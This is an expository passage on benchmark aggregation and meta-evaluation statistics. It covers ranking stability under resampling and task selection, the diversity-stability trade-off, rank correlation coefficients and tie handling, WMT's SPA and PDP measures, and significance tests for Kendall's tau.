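The number of tasks a developer trains on is only a rough measure of the effort involved. MMLU's subjects are all in one public dataset, so training on 57 of them might be as easy as training on 16, although Gordienko and colleagues argue that wider cheating is easier to detect. They also acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer, since training on leaked data may raise a score only partly and can make the model worse at other tasks.

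Mean win rate can be among the easiest rules to upset by adding models, even when it is the hardest to rig by training. Win rates depend on which models take part, so a developer who can submit several may be able to change the order of the leaders. HELM Capabilities, a 2025 version of the benchmark, used mean scores instead, partly because of this dependence and partly because small differences in scores could change the win rates.

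### A different sample of questions

Even without errors or cheating, the ranking depends on which questions are in the test. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues estimated this effect with the bootstrap, which draws as many questions as the original test has, at random and with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. They drew 10,000 such samples for each MMLU subject and recalculated accuracy, running time and output length, using the same samples for every model.

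The experiment covered the 3,825 profiles in which pairwise majority had originally given a proper ranking. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1 percent of the samples, and the whole order stayed the same in 75.6 percent. Most of these profiles contain only three or four models. A leaderboard with dozens of models would keep its whole order much less often, because it has many more close pairs. The experiment tested only pairwise majority, so it provides no evidence on whether another rule would have been more stable.

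Running time also varies for reasons unrelated to the questions, such as the hardware. Gordienko and colleagues let each model's time vary independently within a fixed range and checked whether any combination of changes could alter the result. When times could change by up to 1 percent, no combination changed the full order in 95.7 percent of profiles, or the winner in 98.2 percent. When times could change by up to 10 percent, those figures fell to 67.3 and 85.5 percent. A 10 percent change is small for running times measured on shared servers, so a ranking that includes running time should probably use repeated measurements.

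How much resampling changes the combined ranking depends on the margins between systems as well as the rule. In the running example, A wins by pairwise majority because it leads B by .02 on two aspects. If a new set of prompts reversed only the fluency lead, B would beat A on two aspects and become the Condorcet winner. B's first place under the rank sum is much harder to change, because A's diversity score would have to rise from .10 to above .50, past C and D, just to tie B's rank sum.

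### Which tasks to include

A different selection of tasks might also have produced a different winner. Colombo and colleagues drew random subsets of the tasks in several benchmarks and compared each subset's ranking with the ranking from all tasks. Kendall's tau between the two was consistently higher for the rank sum than for the mean, most clearly when a quarter to three-quarters of the tasks remained. However, each rule's subset rankings were compared with that rule's own full ranking, so the test measures consistency and not whether the full ranking was right.

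Oh examined how much removing a fifth of the tasks could change a ranking in the worst case, instead of removing random subsets. Among MMLU's top 20 models, removing the right tasks could reverse 35 percent of the comparisons. On a benchmark for forecasting time series, 57 percent could be reversed when using absolute errors and 75 percent when using squared errors, for the same models and datasets. Squaring gives more weight to the largest errors, so a few datasets can largely determine the mean.

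Oh also found that comparisons failed about as often with 7 MMLU subjects as with all 57, and concluded that adding similar tasks does not make a ranking more stable. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Oh's checks use shares of tasks, or differences relative to the variation between tasks, and there is no reason to expect either to improve as tasks are added. But winning 58 percent of 2,000 tasks is much stronger evidence that a model usually wins than winning 58 percent of 20.

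Some benchmarks are so repetitive that a few of their tasks rank systems in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, compared the order of systems on a few selected tasks with their order on the full benchmark. Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement on which 1 means identical rankings, ranged from .75 on CyberGym to .99 on WideSearch. The tasks were chosen using the full results, so the same number chosen without them would probably match the full ranking less closely.

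Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Metritocracy*, worked out how many metrics a smaller benchmark needs to represent the full one in every possible case. It represents the full one if, for every system and every *r*, the share of metrics that place the system in the top *r* differs by at most *ε* between the two benchmarks. With *N* systems, this requires on the order of log(*N*)/*ε*² metrics, regardless of how many the full benchmark has.

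The condition also limits how far the rank sum can shift, because a system's average rank can change by at most *ε*(*N* − 1). With 20 systems and an *ε* of .05, the limit is just under one place. But log(20)/.05² is about 1,200, more metrics than most benchmarks have. Smaller benchmarks can still work well in practice, but only because real metrics tend to resemble one another.

### Diversity and stability

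That resemblance makes a ranking stable, but it also means that the extra tasks add little. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured both sides of this problem. By diversity they mean disagreement between the tasks' rankings, which has nothing to do with variety of wording. With *N* systems and *T* tasks, their formula is

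diversity = 1 − 12*S* / [*T*²(*N*³ − *N*)]

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each system's rank sum and the average rank sum. When all tasks agree, the rank sums are as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. When the rankings cancel one another out, the rank sums are equal and diversity is 1. In the running example, the rank sums are 7, 5, 11, 10 and 12, with an average of 9, so *S* is 34. If the three aspects agreed completely, the rank sums would be 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and *S* would be 90. The diversity of the profile is therefore 1 − 34/90, or .62.

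Zhang and Hardt's other measure, sensitivity, is the most that supposedly irrelevant changes can alter the final ranking. For benchmarks that use mean scores, they replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it works like giving the task less weight. They then search for the mix of weights that reverses the most pairs of models. In the running example, the worst mix gives almost all the weight to fluency and changes the order from B D C A E to A B C D E. This reverses four of the ten pairs, so the sensitivity is .40.

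Across the benchmarks that use mean scores, diversity and sensitivity correlated at .96. GLUE had a diversity of .16, and the worst mix of weights reversed 11 percent of its pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks range from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of .82, and the worst mix reversed 54 percent. Zhang and Hardt found no benchmark that was clearly better than a blend of two artificial extremes, one with a single task copied 100 times and the other with random scores.

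Part of this trade-off is arithmetic, because only pairs on which tasks disagree can change order. If every task puts X above Y, no set of weights can put Y first. The measure also allows up to 99 percent of a task's answers to become random, which practically removes the task. When at least half of the answers stayed correct, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54 to 13 percent, but a single model could still move by 45 percent of the table's length.

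For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of models alone and then added whichever weaker models most changed the order of those top models. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the top-fifth list or more. Seven of the 11 benchmarks cover only 26 models, though, so the top fifth has about five models and half the list is two places. The correlation with diversity was lower, at .61, which Zhang and Hardt attribute partly to missing scores.

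Later work supports the trade-off indirectly. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues found that profiles met the conditions that rule out cycles more often when the metrics' rankings agreed more closely. In Oh's comparison of ten leaderboards, at least one check failed for 39 percent of pairs on MMLU and for 62 to 75 percent on the forecasting benchmark, which combines data from unrelated sources. Oh did not measure how much the tasks' rankings disagreed, so other differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap.

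Stability is a poor goal on its own. Dropping diversity of wording from the running example would leave fluency and coherence, which agree on nine of the ten pairs. The combined ranking would then be very stable, with A first under any weights, even though A is the repetitive configuration that human readers ranked last.

### What to report with a combined ranking

A published ranking should come with enough information for readers to see which places are secure. Most of it requires no new experiments. Oh recommends giving win rates and effect sizes alongside the mean, and writing "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all the evidence supports. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a free Python package, calculates Zhang and Hardt's two measures. For the five configurations, a short stability report could look like this:

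| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Winner under different rules | B by raw mean and rank sum, A by pairwise majority |
| Removing one aspect | By raw mean and rank sum, B stays first without fluency or without coherence, but A is first without diversity |
| Weight at which the winner changes | On raw scores, A overtakes B when diversity has less than about 3.8 percent of the weight |
| Disagreement between aspects | .62 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
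| Largest change from reweighting | 4 of 10 pairs reversed |

If scores for individual texts are available, the evaluator should also run a bootstrap, using the same resampled prompts for every system and repeating the whole calculation, including any normalisation, for each sample. The report can then show how often the winner stays first and the range of places each system occupies in, say, 95 percent of samples. Systems whose order often changes between samples are better shown as tied.

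If the rule uses ranks or win rates, the report also needs a fixed list of systems and a second ranking that leaves out near-copies. If models may have been trained on the test, the smallest number of tasks that would lift the runner-up into first place is more relevant than the median over all models.

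## Rank correlation coefficients and what each one counts

Evaluators usually report a single number between −1 and 1 when they check a combined ranking against human readers, or one metric against another. Several formulas produce such a number, and they can give quite different values for the same data because some count only which of two systems ranks higher, while others also count the distance between them.

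### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs, *C*, minus the number of discordant pairs, *D*, divided by the number of all pairs:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

In the running example, fluency gives the order A B C D E and the human readers give D B E C A. Both put B above C, B above E and D above E. They disagree on the other seven pairs: the four that include A, plus B and D, C and D, and C and E. Tau is therefore (3 − 7)/10 = −.40. The minus sign means only that most pairs are in opposite orders.

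Tau is the Kendall distance on another scale. Without ties, if two rankings differ on *K* of *P* pairs, then *τ* = 1 − 2*K*/*P*, which is 1 − 14/10 = −.4 here. The Kemeny consensus has the smallest total distance to the rankings in the profile, so it also has the highest average tau with them. In the example, that average is .53 for the Kemeny order A B D C E and .47 for the rank-sum order.

The same count also gives pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. For fluency and the human ranking it is .30. Without ties,

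*τ* = 2 × accuracy − 1, and accuracy = (*τ* + 1)/2

Machine translation researchers adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that this measure is a rescaled tau, which the paper usually credited with it did not mention.

Tau is easier to interpret as a share of pairs. A tau of .20 means that two rankings put 60 percent of pairs in the same order, and the tau of .80 that Himmi and colleagues found between two ways of adding up ranks means 90 percent. In the study of anchors by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 22 models formed 231 pairs, so the best anchor's tau of .96 corresponds to about 5 reversed pairs and the worst anchor's .82 to about 21.

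### Spearman's rho and Pearson's r

Tau gives every pair the same weight. Spearman's rho and Pearson's r, the other two common coefficients, give more weight to pairs that are far apart. One formula covers all three. For each pair of systems, let *a* be the difference between them according to the first method and *b* the difference according to the second. Then

coefficient = sum of *a* × *b* / √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²)

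with the sums running over all pairs. If *a* and *b* record only which system is ahead, as +1 or −1, the result is tau. If they are differences in rank, it is rho, and if they are differences in score, it is *r*. Textbooks usually define *r* by each score's deviation from the mean, but DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, prove that using the differences between pairs gives the same value.

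For rho there is a shortcut when no ranks are tied. With *d* for the difference between a system's two ranks,

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The absolute differences between the fluency and human rankings for A to E are 4, 0, 1, 3 and 2. Their squares add up to 30, so rho is 1 − 180/120 = −.50, lower than the tau of −.40. The pair A and D accounts for much of the gap. A is three places above D in the fluency ranking and four places below it in the human ranking. When rho is calculated from the products of these differences over all pairs, A and D contribute −12 to a numerator of −25. Tau gives that pair the same weight as C and E, which are one place apart in the human ranking.

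Pearson's *r* requires scores, and the human column of the example contains only ranks, so we compare fluency and diversity instead. For these two criteria, tau and rho are both −.40, and *r* is −.52. If A's diversity score were .44 instead of .10, A would still rank last on diversity, so tau and rho would not change, but *r* would move to −.14. This sensitivity to the distances between scores is a strength only if those distances are meaningful.

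Two sets of scores can also put systems in the same order and still have an *r* well below 1. If readers give five systems 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a metric gives them 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, tau and rho are 1 but *r* is .76, because the points lie on a curve instead of a straight line. A noisy metric, which follows the overall trend but often confuses neighbours, can have a high *r* and a much lower tau. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, plot an invented metric of each kind. *r* is much higher than tau for the noisy metric and much lower for the curved one, and rho is close to the higher of the two in both cases. They advise reporting both *r* and tau when an evaluator cares about distances as well as order. They also show that one extreme point can raise *r*. When they add a text that both methods score at 100, the noisy metric's *r* rises to .99, while its tau is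 .82.

### Tied scores

Whole systems rarely tie, because their scores are averages over many texts. Single texts tie all the time, especially when people or LLM judges rate them on a short scale. Suppose readers and an LLM judge each rate five texts from 1 to 5:

| | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| LLM judge | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Five of the ten pairs are concordant and one, V and X, is discordant. Only the readers tie W and X, only the judge ties W with Y and W with Z, and both tie Y and Z. In the formulas below, *H* is the number of pairs tied only by the humans (here 1), *M* the number tied only by the metric or judge (2), and *B* the number tied by both (1). The formulas come from Deutsch and colleagues' survey of the variants, which uses another name for gamma.

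| Coefficient | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (*C* − *D*) / all pairs | .40 |
| Tau-b | (*C* − *D*) / √[(*C* + *D* + *H*)(*C* + *D* + *M*)] | .53 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*) | .67 |
| Translation variant of 2010 | (*C* − *D* − *M*) / (*C* + *D* + *M*) | .25 |
| Translation variant of 2014 | (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D* + *M*) | .50 |
| Tau-eq | (*C* + *B* − *D* − *H* − *M*) / all pairs | .20 |
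| Accuracy with ties | (*C* + *B*) / all pairs | .60 |

The same ratings therefore give anything from .20 to .67, and "Kendall's tau" could refer to most of these rows.

Tau-a, Kendall's original coefficient, cannot reach 1 when there are ties. A judge who copied the readers' ratings exactly would get only .80, because two of the ten pairs would be tied. Tau-b corrects for this and would give that judge 1. The general formula above gives tau-b if *a* and *b* are 0 for tied pairs. Gamma leaves out every tied pair, so a judge can get a high gamma by ranking only the easy pairs and tying the rest.

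The two translation variants, like gamma, leave out pairs that the human judges tied. When the metric ties a pair, the 2010 variant counts an error, while the 2014 variant scores it zero but keeps the pair in the total. Both variants come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a competition for metrics that score translations. WMT used the 2010 variant from 2010 to 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020, gamma's formula in 2013, the 2014 variant from 2014 to 2016, and tau-b in 2021 and 2022. Values from different years are therefore hard to compare.

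Deutsch and colleagues proposed the last two rows of the table because none of the others gives a metric credit for predicting a human tie. Their example has six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the top two translations, so it gets 1 of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores the translations 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which breaks all six tied pairs. Gamma and the two translation variants give the first metric .78 and the second 1, while accuracy with ties gives them .93 and .60.

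(The survey also includes tau-c, meant for two scales with different numbers of values. The printed formula lacks a factor of 2, so it can never exceed one half, and the values the paper gives for it are half as large as they should be.)

### More than two rankings

Kendall's *W*, the coefficient of concordance, measures how far any number of rankings agree. Without ties, *W* is the spread of the systems' rank sums (*S* in Zhang and Hardt's diversity formula) divided by the largest possible spread, so it equals 1 minus their diversity measure. For the rankings by fluency, coherence and diversity, *W* is 34/90, or .38.

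*W* runs from 0 to 1 and is never negative, because three or more rankings cannot all be the reverse of one another. For *T* rankings, it is a rescaled average of Spearman's rho over all pairs of rankings:

average *ρ* = (*T* × *W* − 1) / (*T* − 1)

In the example, the three rhos are .90 for fluency and coherence, −.40 for fluency and diversity, and −.30 for coherence and diversity. Their average is .07, and (3 × .378 − 1)/2 gives the same figure. The average rho is easier to interpret than *W*, because unrelated rankings have an expected rho of 0 but an expected *W* of 1/*T*. A *W* of .38 from three rankings is barely above the .33 expected by chance, whereas the same value from twenty rankings would indicate real agreement.

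Different patterns of agreement can also give the same *W*. In the example, two aspects agree almost completely and the third opposes both, but three rankings that were all weakly related to each other could produce that value too. A table of the pairwise coefficients shows the difference.

### Giving the top places more weight

Someone choosing a system to deploy cares more about the first few places than about the order of the worst systems. Several coefficients give the top of the list more weight. One of them, the average-precision correlation or tau-AP, comes from research on search engines and stays close to tau. It takes one ranking as the reference and goes down the other from second place. For the system in place *i*, let *c*(*i*) be the number of systems above it that the reference also puts above it. Then

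*τ*AP = [2/(*n* − 1)] × [*c*(2)/1 + *c*(3)/2 + … + *c*(*n*)/(*n* − 1)] − 1

In tau-AP, each place below the first contributes the share of the systems above it that belong there. An error near the top lowers the score more because the share there is taken over only one or two systems. With five systems, swapping the last two gives a tau of .80 and a tau-AP of .88. Swapping the first two gives the same tau but a tau-AP of .50.

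The table compares five orders from the running example with the human ranking, D B E C A, as the reference.

| Order | Concordant–discordant | Tau | Rho | Tau-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency: A B C D E | 3–7 | −.40 | −.50 | −.50 |
| Coherence: A B D C E | 4–6 | −.20 | −.20 | −.42 |
| Diversity: B E D C A | 8–2 | .60 | .70 | .50 |
| Rank sum: B A D C E | 5–5 | .00 | .10 | .08 |
| Raw mean: B D C A E | 7–3 | .40 | .60 | .25 |

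Coherence has a much lower tau-AP than tau because it ranks the readers' last choice first. The raw mean also has a lower tau-AP than tau because it ranks B above D, the readers' favourite. Diversity alone agrees more closely with the readers' ranking than either combined order does on all three coefficients, though with five systems, swapping two adjacent systems changes tau by .20.

Tau-AP is not symmetric. With fluency as the reference and the human order as the list to check, its value is −.33 instead of −.50. This asymmetry suits a comparison with a trusted human ranking, but for two metrics of equal standing, averaging the values from the two directions is better.

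### Whole systems or single texts

All the coefficients so far apply to any two lists of numbers. An evaluator with scores for *N* systems on *M* prompts, from both a metric and human readers, still has to decide which numbers go into the lists. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to do this. Its names for them conflict with those used by Deutsch and colleagues, who call a prompt an "item" where Gao and colleagues call it an "input".

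| What one coefficient compares | Number of coefficients to average | Gao and colleagues | Deutsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *N* systems' mean scores | 1 | System level | System level |
| The *N* outputs for one prompt | *M* | Input level | Group-by-item |
| The *M* outputs of one system | *N* | Item level | Group-by-system |
| All *N* × *M* outputs together | 1 | Global level | No grouping |

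The first row is the system-level correlation, which shows whether a metric can rank systems. The other three are instance-level. Grouping by prompt tests whether a metric can pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. Grouping by system tests whether it can identify where one system does well or badly. Pooling everything mixes these two tests.

A small invented case shows how much this matters. Three systems answer an easy prompt and a hard one:

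| | X, easy | Y, easy | Z, easy | X, hard | Y, hard | Z, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Metric | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The metric reverses the readers' order on both prompts, so tau is −1 both when grouped by prompt and at the system level. Grouped by system, tau is +1, because the readers and the metric both score every system higher on the easy prompt. Pooling all six texts gives a tau of .20 and a Pearson's *r* of .86. Someone who saw only the .86 would think the metric was good, although it would pick the worst system every time.

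The same thing happens with real data. The 2024 WMT competition included two deliberately handicapped metrics, one that used only the source text and one that used only the reference translation. Neither used the translation it was scoring, so each gave every translation of a sentence the same score. On English to German, DiIanni and Deutsch found pooled Pearson correlations of .26 and .25 for them, which put them 13th and 15th out of 26 metrics, ahead of several that used the translations.

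### Which correlation measure is most dependable?

Gao and colleagues combined the four groupings with Pearson's *r*, Spearman's rho and tau-b to get 12 correlation measures. They used these to compare 32 metrics with 30 sets of human ratings from six datasets, which covered summarization, translation, stories, dialogue and text written from structured data. Eighteen of the metrics were OpenAI models prompted to give scores in various ways. Any two of the 12 measures ranked the metrics differently, and the choice of grouping mattered more than the choice of coefficient.

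The study compared the measures on discriminative power and ranking consistency. Discriminative power is the average *p*-value from tests of whether two metrics differ in their correlation with human judgments, so lower is better. To measure ranking consistency, the study split the prompts at random into two halves, ranked the 32 metrics on each half and computed tau between the two rankings, averaging over 1,000 splits.

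| Grouping | Coefficient | Average *p*-value | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts pooled | Pearson | .107 | .774 |
| | Kendall | .125 | .753 |
| By prompt | Pearson | .128 | .768 |
| | Kendall | .149 | .739 |
| By system | Pearson | .168 | .653 |
| | Kendall | .192 | .618 |
| System level | Pearson | .136 | .698 |
| | Kendall | .381 | .486 |

Spearman's rho was usually between the other two. Gao and colleagues conclude that Pearson's *r* on pooled texts is the best measure overall. But both tests favor measures with clear and repeatable results, regardless of what they measure. Pooled correlations can be repeatable because some prompts are reliably harder than others, which has nothing to do with telling good systems from bad. Pearson's *r* grouped by prompt avoids this problem and was almost as consistent (.768 against .774).

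System-level tau did worst largely because these datasets have only 5 to 16 systems. With five systems, tau has 11 possible values, and a small change in the data can reverse a pair. Pearson's *r* did much better at the system level because it uses the sizes of the differences. An evaluator who wants to know whether a metric ranks systems correctly still needs a system-level measure, even a noisy one, because an instance-level correlation doesn't measure that, however precise it is.

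The third test concerned how finely a judge's scores are graded. A five-point scale has 5 possible values, but the average of three raters' scores has 13. Gao and colleagues made the LLM judges' scores finer by sampling each judge up to ten times and averaging. This raised most correlations with human ratings. System-level correlations and those using tau-b hardly changed, which Gao and colleagues count against those measures. But system-level scores are already averages over many texts, so finer scores for each text make little difference.

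### How ties can raise a score

When outputs are grouped by prompt, tau-b is undefined for any prompt on which a metric gives every output the same score, because the denominator is zero. Evaluators usually leave such prompts out of the average, so tied scores can exclude the prompts that are hard for the metric to score. Pearson's *r* and Spearman's rho have the same flaw.

Deutsch and colleagues tried this with Metric-X, one of the best entries of the 2022 competition. They sorted its scores into a few equally wide bands and replaced each score with the number of its band. Close scores became ties, many prompts dropped out, and the average tau-b on the remaining prompts rose by a wide margin, even though the metric itself had not improved.

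The flaw had already distorted the published results, though there is no sign this was deliberate. On English to German, the metric MaTESe had a tau-b of .281 and Metric-X had .270. But MaTESe produces many ties, so its figure came from 773 source texts, while Metric-X's came from 1,133. On those 773 texts, Metric-X scored higher, .296 to .281.

The 2010 variant has the opposite fault, since a tie can only lower the score. Under it, MaTESe scored −.459. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its score to about .15, again without improving the metric itself.

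Accuracy with ties closes both loopholes, because it is always defined and random changes to the ties can lower a metric's score as easily as raise it. But it penalizes metrics with finely graded scores, which almost never tie exactly and so rarely match a human tie. In the 2022 data for English to German, the human scores tied on 53 percent of pairs, mostly because professional translators had found no errors in either translation, while Metric-X's scores tied on only 0.7 percent.

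Tie calibration deals with this by treating small score differences as ties. For each metric, the procedure tests every difference between two outputs' scores as a threshold, counts pairs with smaller differences as tied, and keeps the threshold with the highest accuracy. For Metric-X, that threshold was 0.04.

The calibrated values are easy to misread. A metric that gave every translation the same score would get .534 on this data, just from the human ties, and the best real metric reached only .605. Calibration also makes .534 the minimum, since a high enough threshold turns any metric into that constant one. The metric REUSE had a tau-b of −.074 with human judgments but a calibrated accuracy of .534. Evidently no threshold did better than one that treated nearly every pair as a tie, so the calibrated accuracy hid the metric's slight disagreement with people.

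The threshold comes from the same data that the evaluator uses to score the metric. For one metric on English to German, using a threshold from the previous year's data changed the accuracy by only about 2 percent. On Chinese to English, the previous year's threshold did not carry over, probably because ties had risen from 23 to 41 percent of pairs. Thresholds also do not produce a ranking. With a threshold of .05 and scores of .80, .84 and .88, the middle text ties with both of the others, but those two do not tie with each other.

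Whether a metric should get credit for matching human ties depends on what those ties mean. Two translations in which an expert finds no errors are probably about equally good. Gao and colleagues point out that on a five-point scale, however, two texts may both get a 4 only because the scale is too coarse to separate them. A metric that separates them may be right, but accuracy with ties would count that as an error.

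### Soft pairwise accuracy

At the system level, exact ties are rare, but near-ties do occur. Even when human readers can barely separate two systems, plain pairwise accuracy gives a metric full credit for ranking them in the same order as the readers and none for the opposite order. Thompson and colleagues devised soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to account for the uncertainty in both the human and the metric rankings.

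It starts with a *p*-value for each pair of systems *i* and *j*, computed separately from the human scores and from the metric's scores:

1. Take the difference between the two systems' mean scores.
2. For each text, swap the two systems' scores or leave them, at random, and compute the difference again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of repeats in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

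A *p* near 0 means that the method clearly prefers *i*, a *p* near 1 that it clearly prefers *j*, and .5 that it cannot tell them apart. SPA is the average over all pairs of

1 − |*p*(human) − *p*(metric)|

The effect is clearest in a few invented cases:

| Human *p* | Metric *p* | Plain accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | .01 | 1 | 1.00 |
| .01 | .45 | 1 | .56 |
| .45 | .55 | 0 | .90 |
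| .45 | .01 | 1 | .56 |

In the third row, the two methods rank different systems higher, but the evidence is weak in both cases, so SPA counts them as nearly agreeing. If all *p*-values were close to 0 or 1, soft and plain accuracy would be almost the same.

SPA separates metrics better than plain accuracy. The 2022 English to German data has 14 systems, which form 91 pairs, so plain accuracy has 92 possible values. The 21 metrics took only 11 of these values, and five metrics tied at one of them. Under SPA, all 21 metrics had different values, and 163 differences between metrics were significant, compared with 108 under plain accuracy. When Thompson and colleagues left out systems at random, the order of the metrics also changed less under SPA.

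The last row of the table shows a weakness of SPA. If a metric is less noisy than human readers, it may detect a real difference that the readers missed, and SPA will penalize it for overconfidence. SPA's baseline also depends on how certain the readers are. A metric with a *p* of .5 on every pair scores .50 if the readers are certain about all of them, and more if they are not. An SPA of .70 therefore means less on a set of closely matched systems, and the formula relating tau to accuracy does not apply to SPA.

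### What translation evaluation uses now

WMT has changed its system-level measure three times, and each measure it replaced had a weakness. According to Thompson and colleagues, WMT used Spearman's rho up to 2013, then switched to Pearson's *r* because rho penalized a swap of two nearly equal systems as heavily as a swap of two very different ones. In 2021 it moved to pairwise accuracy, partly because a few unusually good or bad systems had too much influence on *r*. Pairwise accuracy, like rho, ignores the size of the difference between systems, and SPA replaced it in 2024.

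*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) still uses SPA at the system level, and uses tie-calibrated accuracy for single texts. It also reports plain pairwise accuracy for comparison with SPA. No metric's two values differed by more than .033, and the order of the metrics was very similar, but SPA divided them into 20 statistically distinct groups and plain accuracy into 10. Switching from systems to single texts had a far larger effect. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, was in the top group for ranking systems and in the 18th for scoring single texts.

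According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models that follows the official procedure, WMT changed its instance-level measure again in 2026, replacing tie-calibrated accuracy with pairwise difference Pearson (PDP). It kept SPA for systems, and the final score is the average of SPA and PDP. The task page from WMT (2026) specifies only that the organizers would judge metrics on single texts and on whole systems.

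DiIanni and Deutsch introduced PDP, which is Pearson's *r* computed on score differences between outputs for the same prompt. The evaluator lists these differences for every prompt, once from the metric's scores and once from the human scores, and correlates the two lists. In the invented case with an easy and a hard prompt, pooled Pearson is .86 but PDP is −1, because PDP never compares answers to different prompts. WMT's 2026 version is "screen-based", which presumably means it compares translations shown together, since annotators rated three at a time on one screen.

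The argument for PDP is that tie-calibrated accuracy treats a trivial difference between two translations like a serious one. DiIanni and Deutsch tested this with artificial metrics, each based on only one category of human-marked error, such as punctuation. Under PDP, a metric's score correlated with the average severity of the errors in its category (Spearman's rho of .74), while under tie-calibrated accuracy it correlated more strongly with the number of errors (.66) than with their severity (.30). A metric that used the translation but not the source came 6th of 26 under tie-calibrated accuracy and 16th under PDP. When a second and third round of human ratings for English to German were scored as if they were metrics, they came first and second under PDP and fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy.

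These results favour PDP if a few serious errors matter more than many small ones, as they usually do in translation. However, like Pearson's *r*, PDP is sensitive to outliers. In tests with artificial noise, it held up well against random errors in all the scores but badly against a single extreme score. DiIanni and Deutsch suggest inspecting the data and capping extreme scores.

Other competitions have not adopted WMT's measure for single texts. The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a conference on spoken-language translation, also uses SPA for systems but uses tau-b for single texts. Its figures for single texts are therefore on a different scale from WMT's, and a value of .40 in one cannot be compared with .40 in the other.

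## How many systems a correlation needs, and what inflates it

In the running example, the diversity ranking has a tau of .60 with the human ranking, and the fluency ranking has −.40. With only five configurations, two unrelated rankings would often agree or disagree that much by chance.

### Testing tau against chance

The usual test assumes that the two rankings are unrelated, so that every order of the systems is equally likely. Five systems have 120 possible orders. Compared with a fixed ranking, they divide up as follows:

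| Discordant pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 1 | .8 | .6 | .4 | .2 | 0 | −.2 | −.4 | −.6 | −.8 | −1 |
| Number of orders | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The two-sided *p*-value is the share of orders whose tau is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For diversity, 28 of the 120 orders have a tau of ±.6 or beyond, so *p* is .23. For fluency, *p* is .48. Even a tau of ±.8 has a *p* of .083, and only identical or fully reversed rankings (2 of the 120 orders, so *p* is .017) give a *p* below the usual .05 threshold. With four systems there are only 24 orders, so even a perfect match has a *p* of .083 and no result can be significant at that threshold.

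An evaluator who decides in advance to look only for positive agreement can halve these values, which makes a tau of .8 significant with five systems. Making that decision after seeing the result invalidates the test.

Some published comparisons are this small. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compares its order of five models with four other rankings and finds taus of .60, .40, .20 and .00. The paper rightly calls these values descriptive, since even the largest has an exact *p* of .23.

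For more systems, listing all the orders becomes tedious, and a normal approximation takes over. If the rankings are unrelated and have no ties, tau has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

√[2(2*n* + 5) / (9*n*(*n* − 1))]

Dividing tau by this number gives a *z*-score. The approximation is poor when there are very few systems. With five, a tau of .8 gives a *z* of 1.96 and a *p* of .050, well below the exact .083. Reducing *C* − *D* from 8 to 7 before calculating *z* corrects for tau moving in steps and gives a *p* of .086.

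| Systems | Pairs | Standard deviation by chance | Smallest tau with a two-sided *p* below .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | .49 | none |
| 5 | 10 | .41 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 15 | .35 | .87 |
| 9 | 36 | .27 | .56 |
| 10 | 45 | .25 | .51 |
| 15 | 105 | .19 | .39 |
| 20 | 190 | .16 | .33 |

Spearman's rho has a larger standard deviation than tau, so the thresholds for tau do not apply to it. Its standard deviation is 1/√(*n* − 1), which is .50 for five systems and .27 for fifteen.

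A non-significant tau is weak evidence that two rankings are unrelated. Suppose a metric's ranking is a noisy copy of the readers' ranking under the Mallows model, with *p* = .2. With five systems, its tau averages .77 but is significant only when the two orders match exactly, which happens 34 percent of the time. The test therefore misses strong agreement in about two cases out of three. With many systems, even weak agreement can be significant. For 22 systems, a tau of .31 is significant, although the two rankings differ on 80 of the 231 pairs.

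### Other texts, other raters, other systems

The test compares an observed tau with the values that random orders produce, but it does not show how much tau would change with different texts, raters or systems. The bootstrap can estimate this, and the result depends on which of these the evaluator resamples. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes three versions of the bootstrap for a table of systems and texts, and raters can be resampled in the same way.

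| Resampled | What the interval covers |
|---|---|
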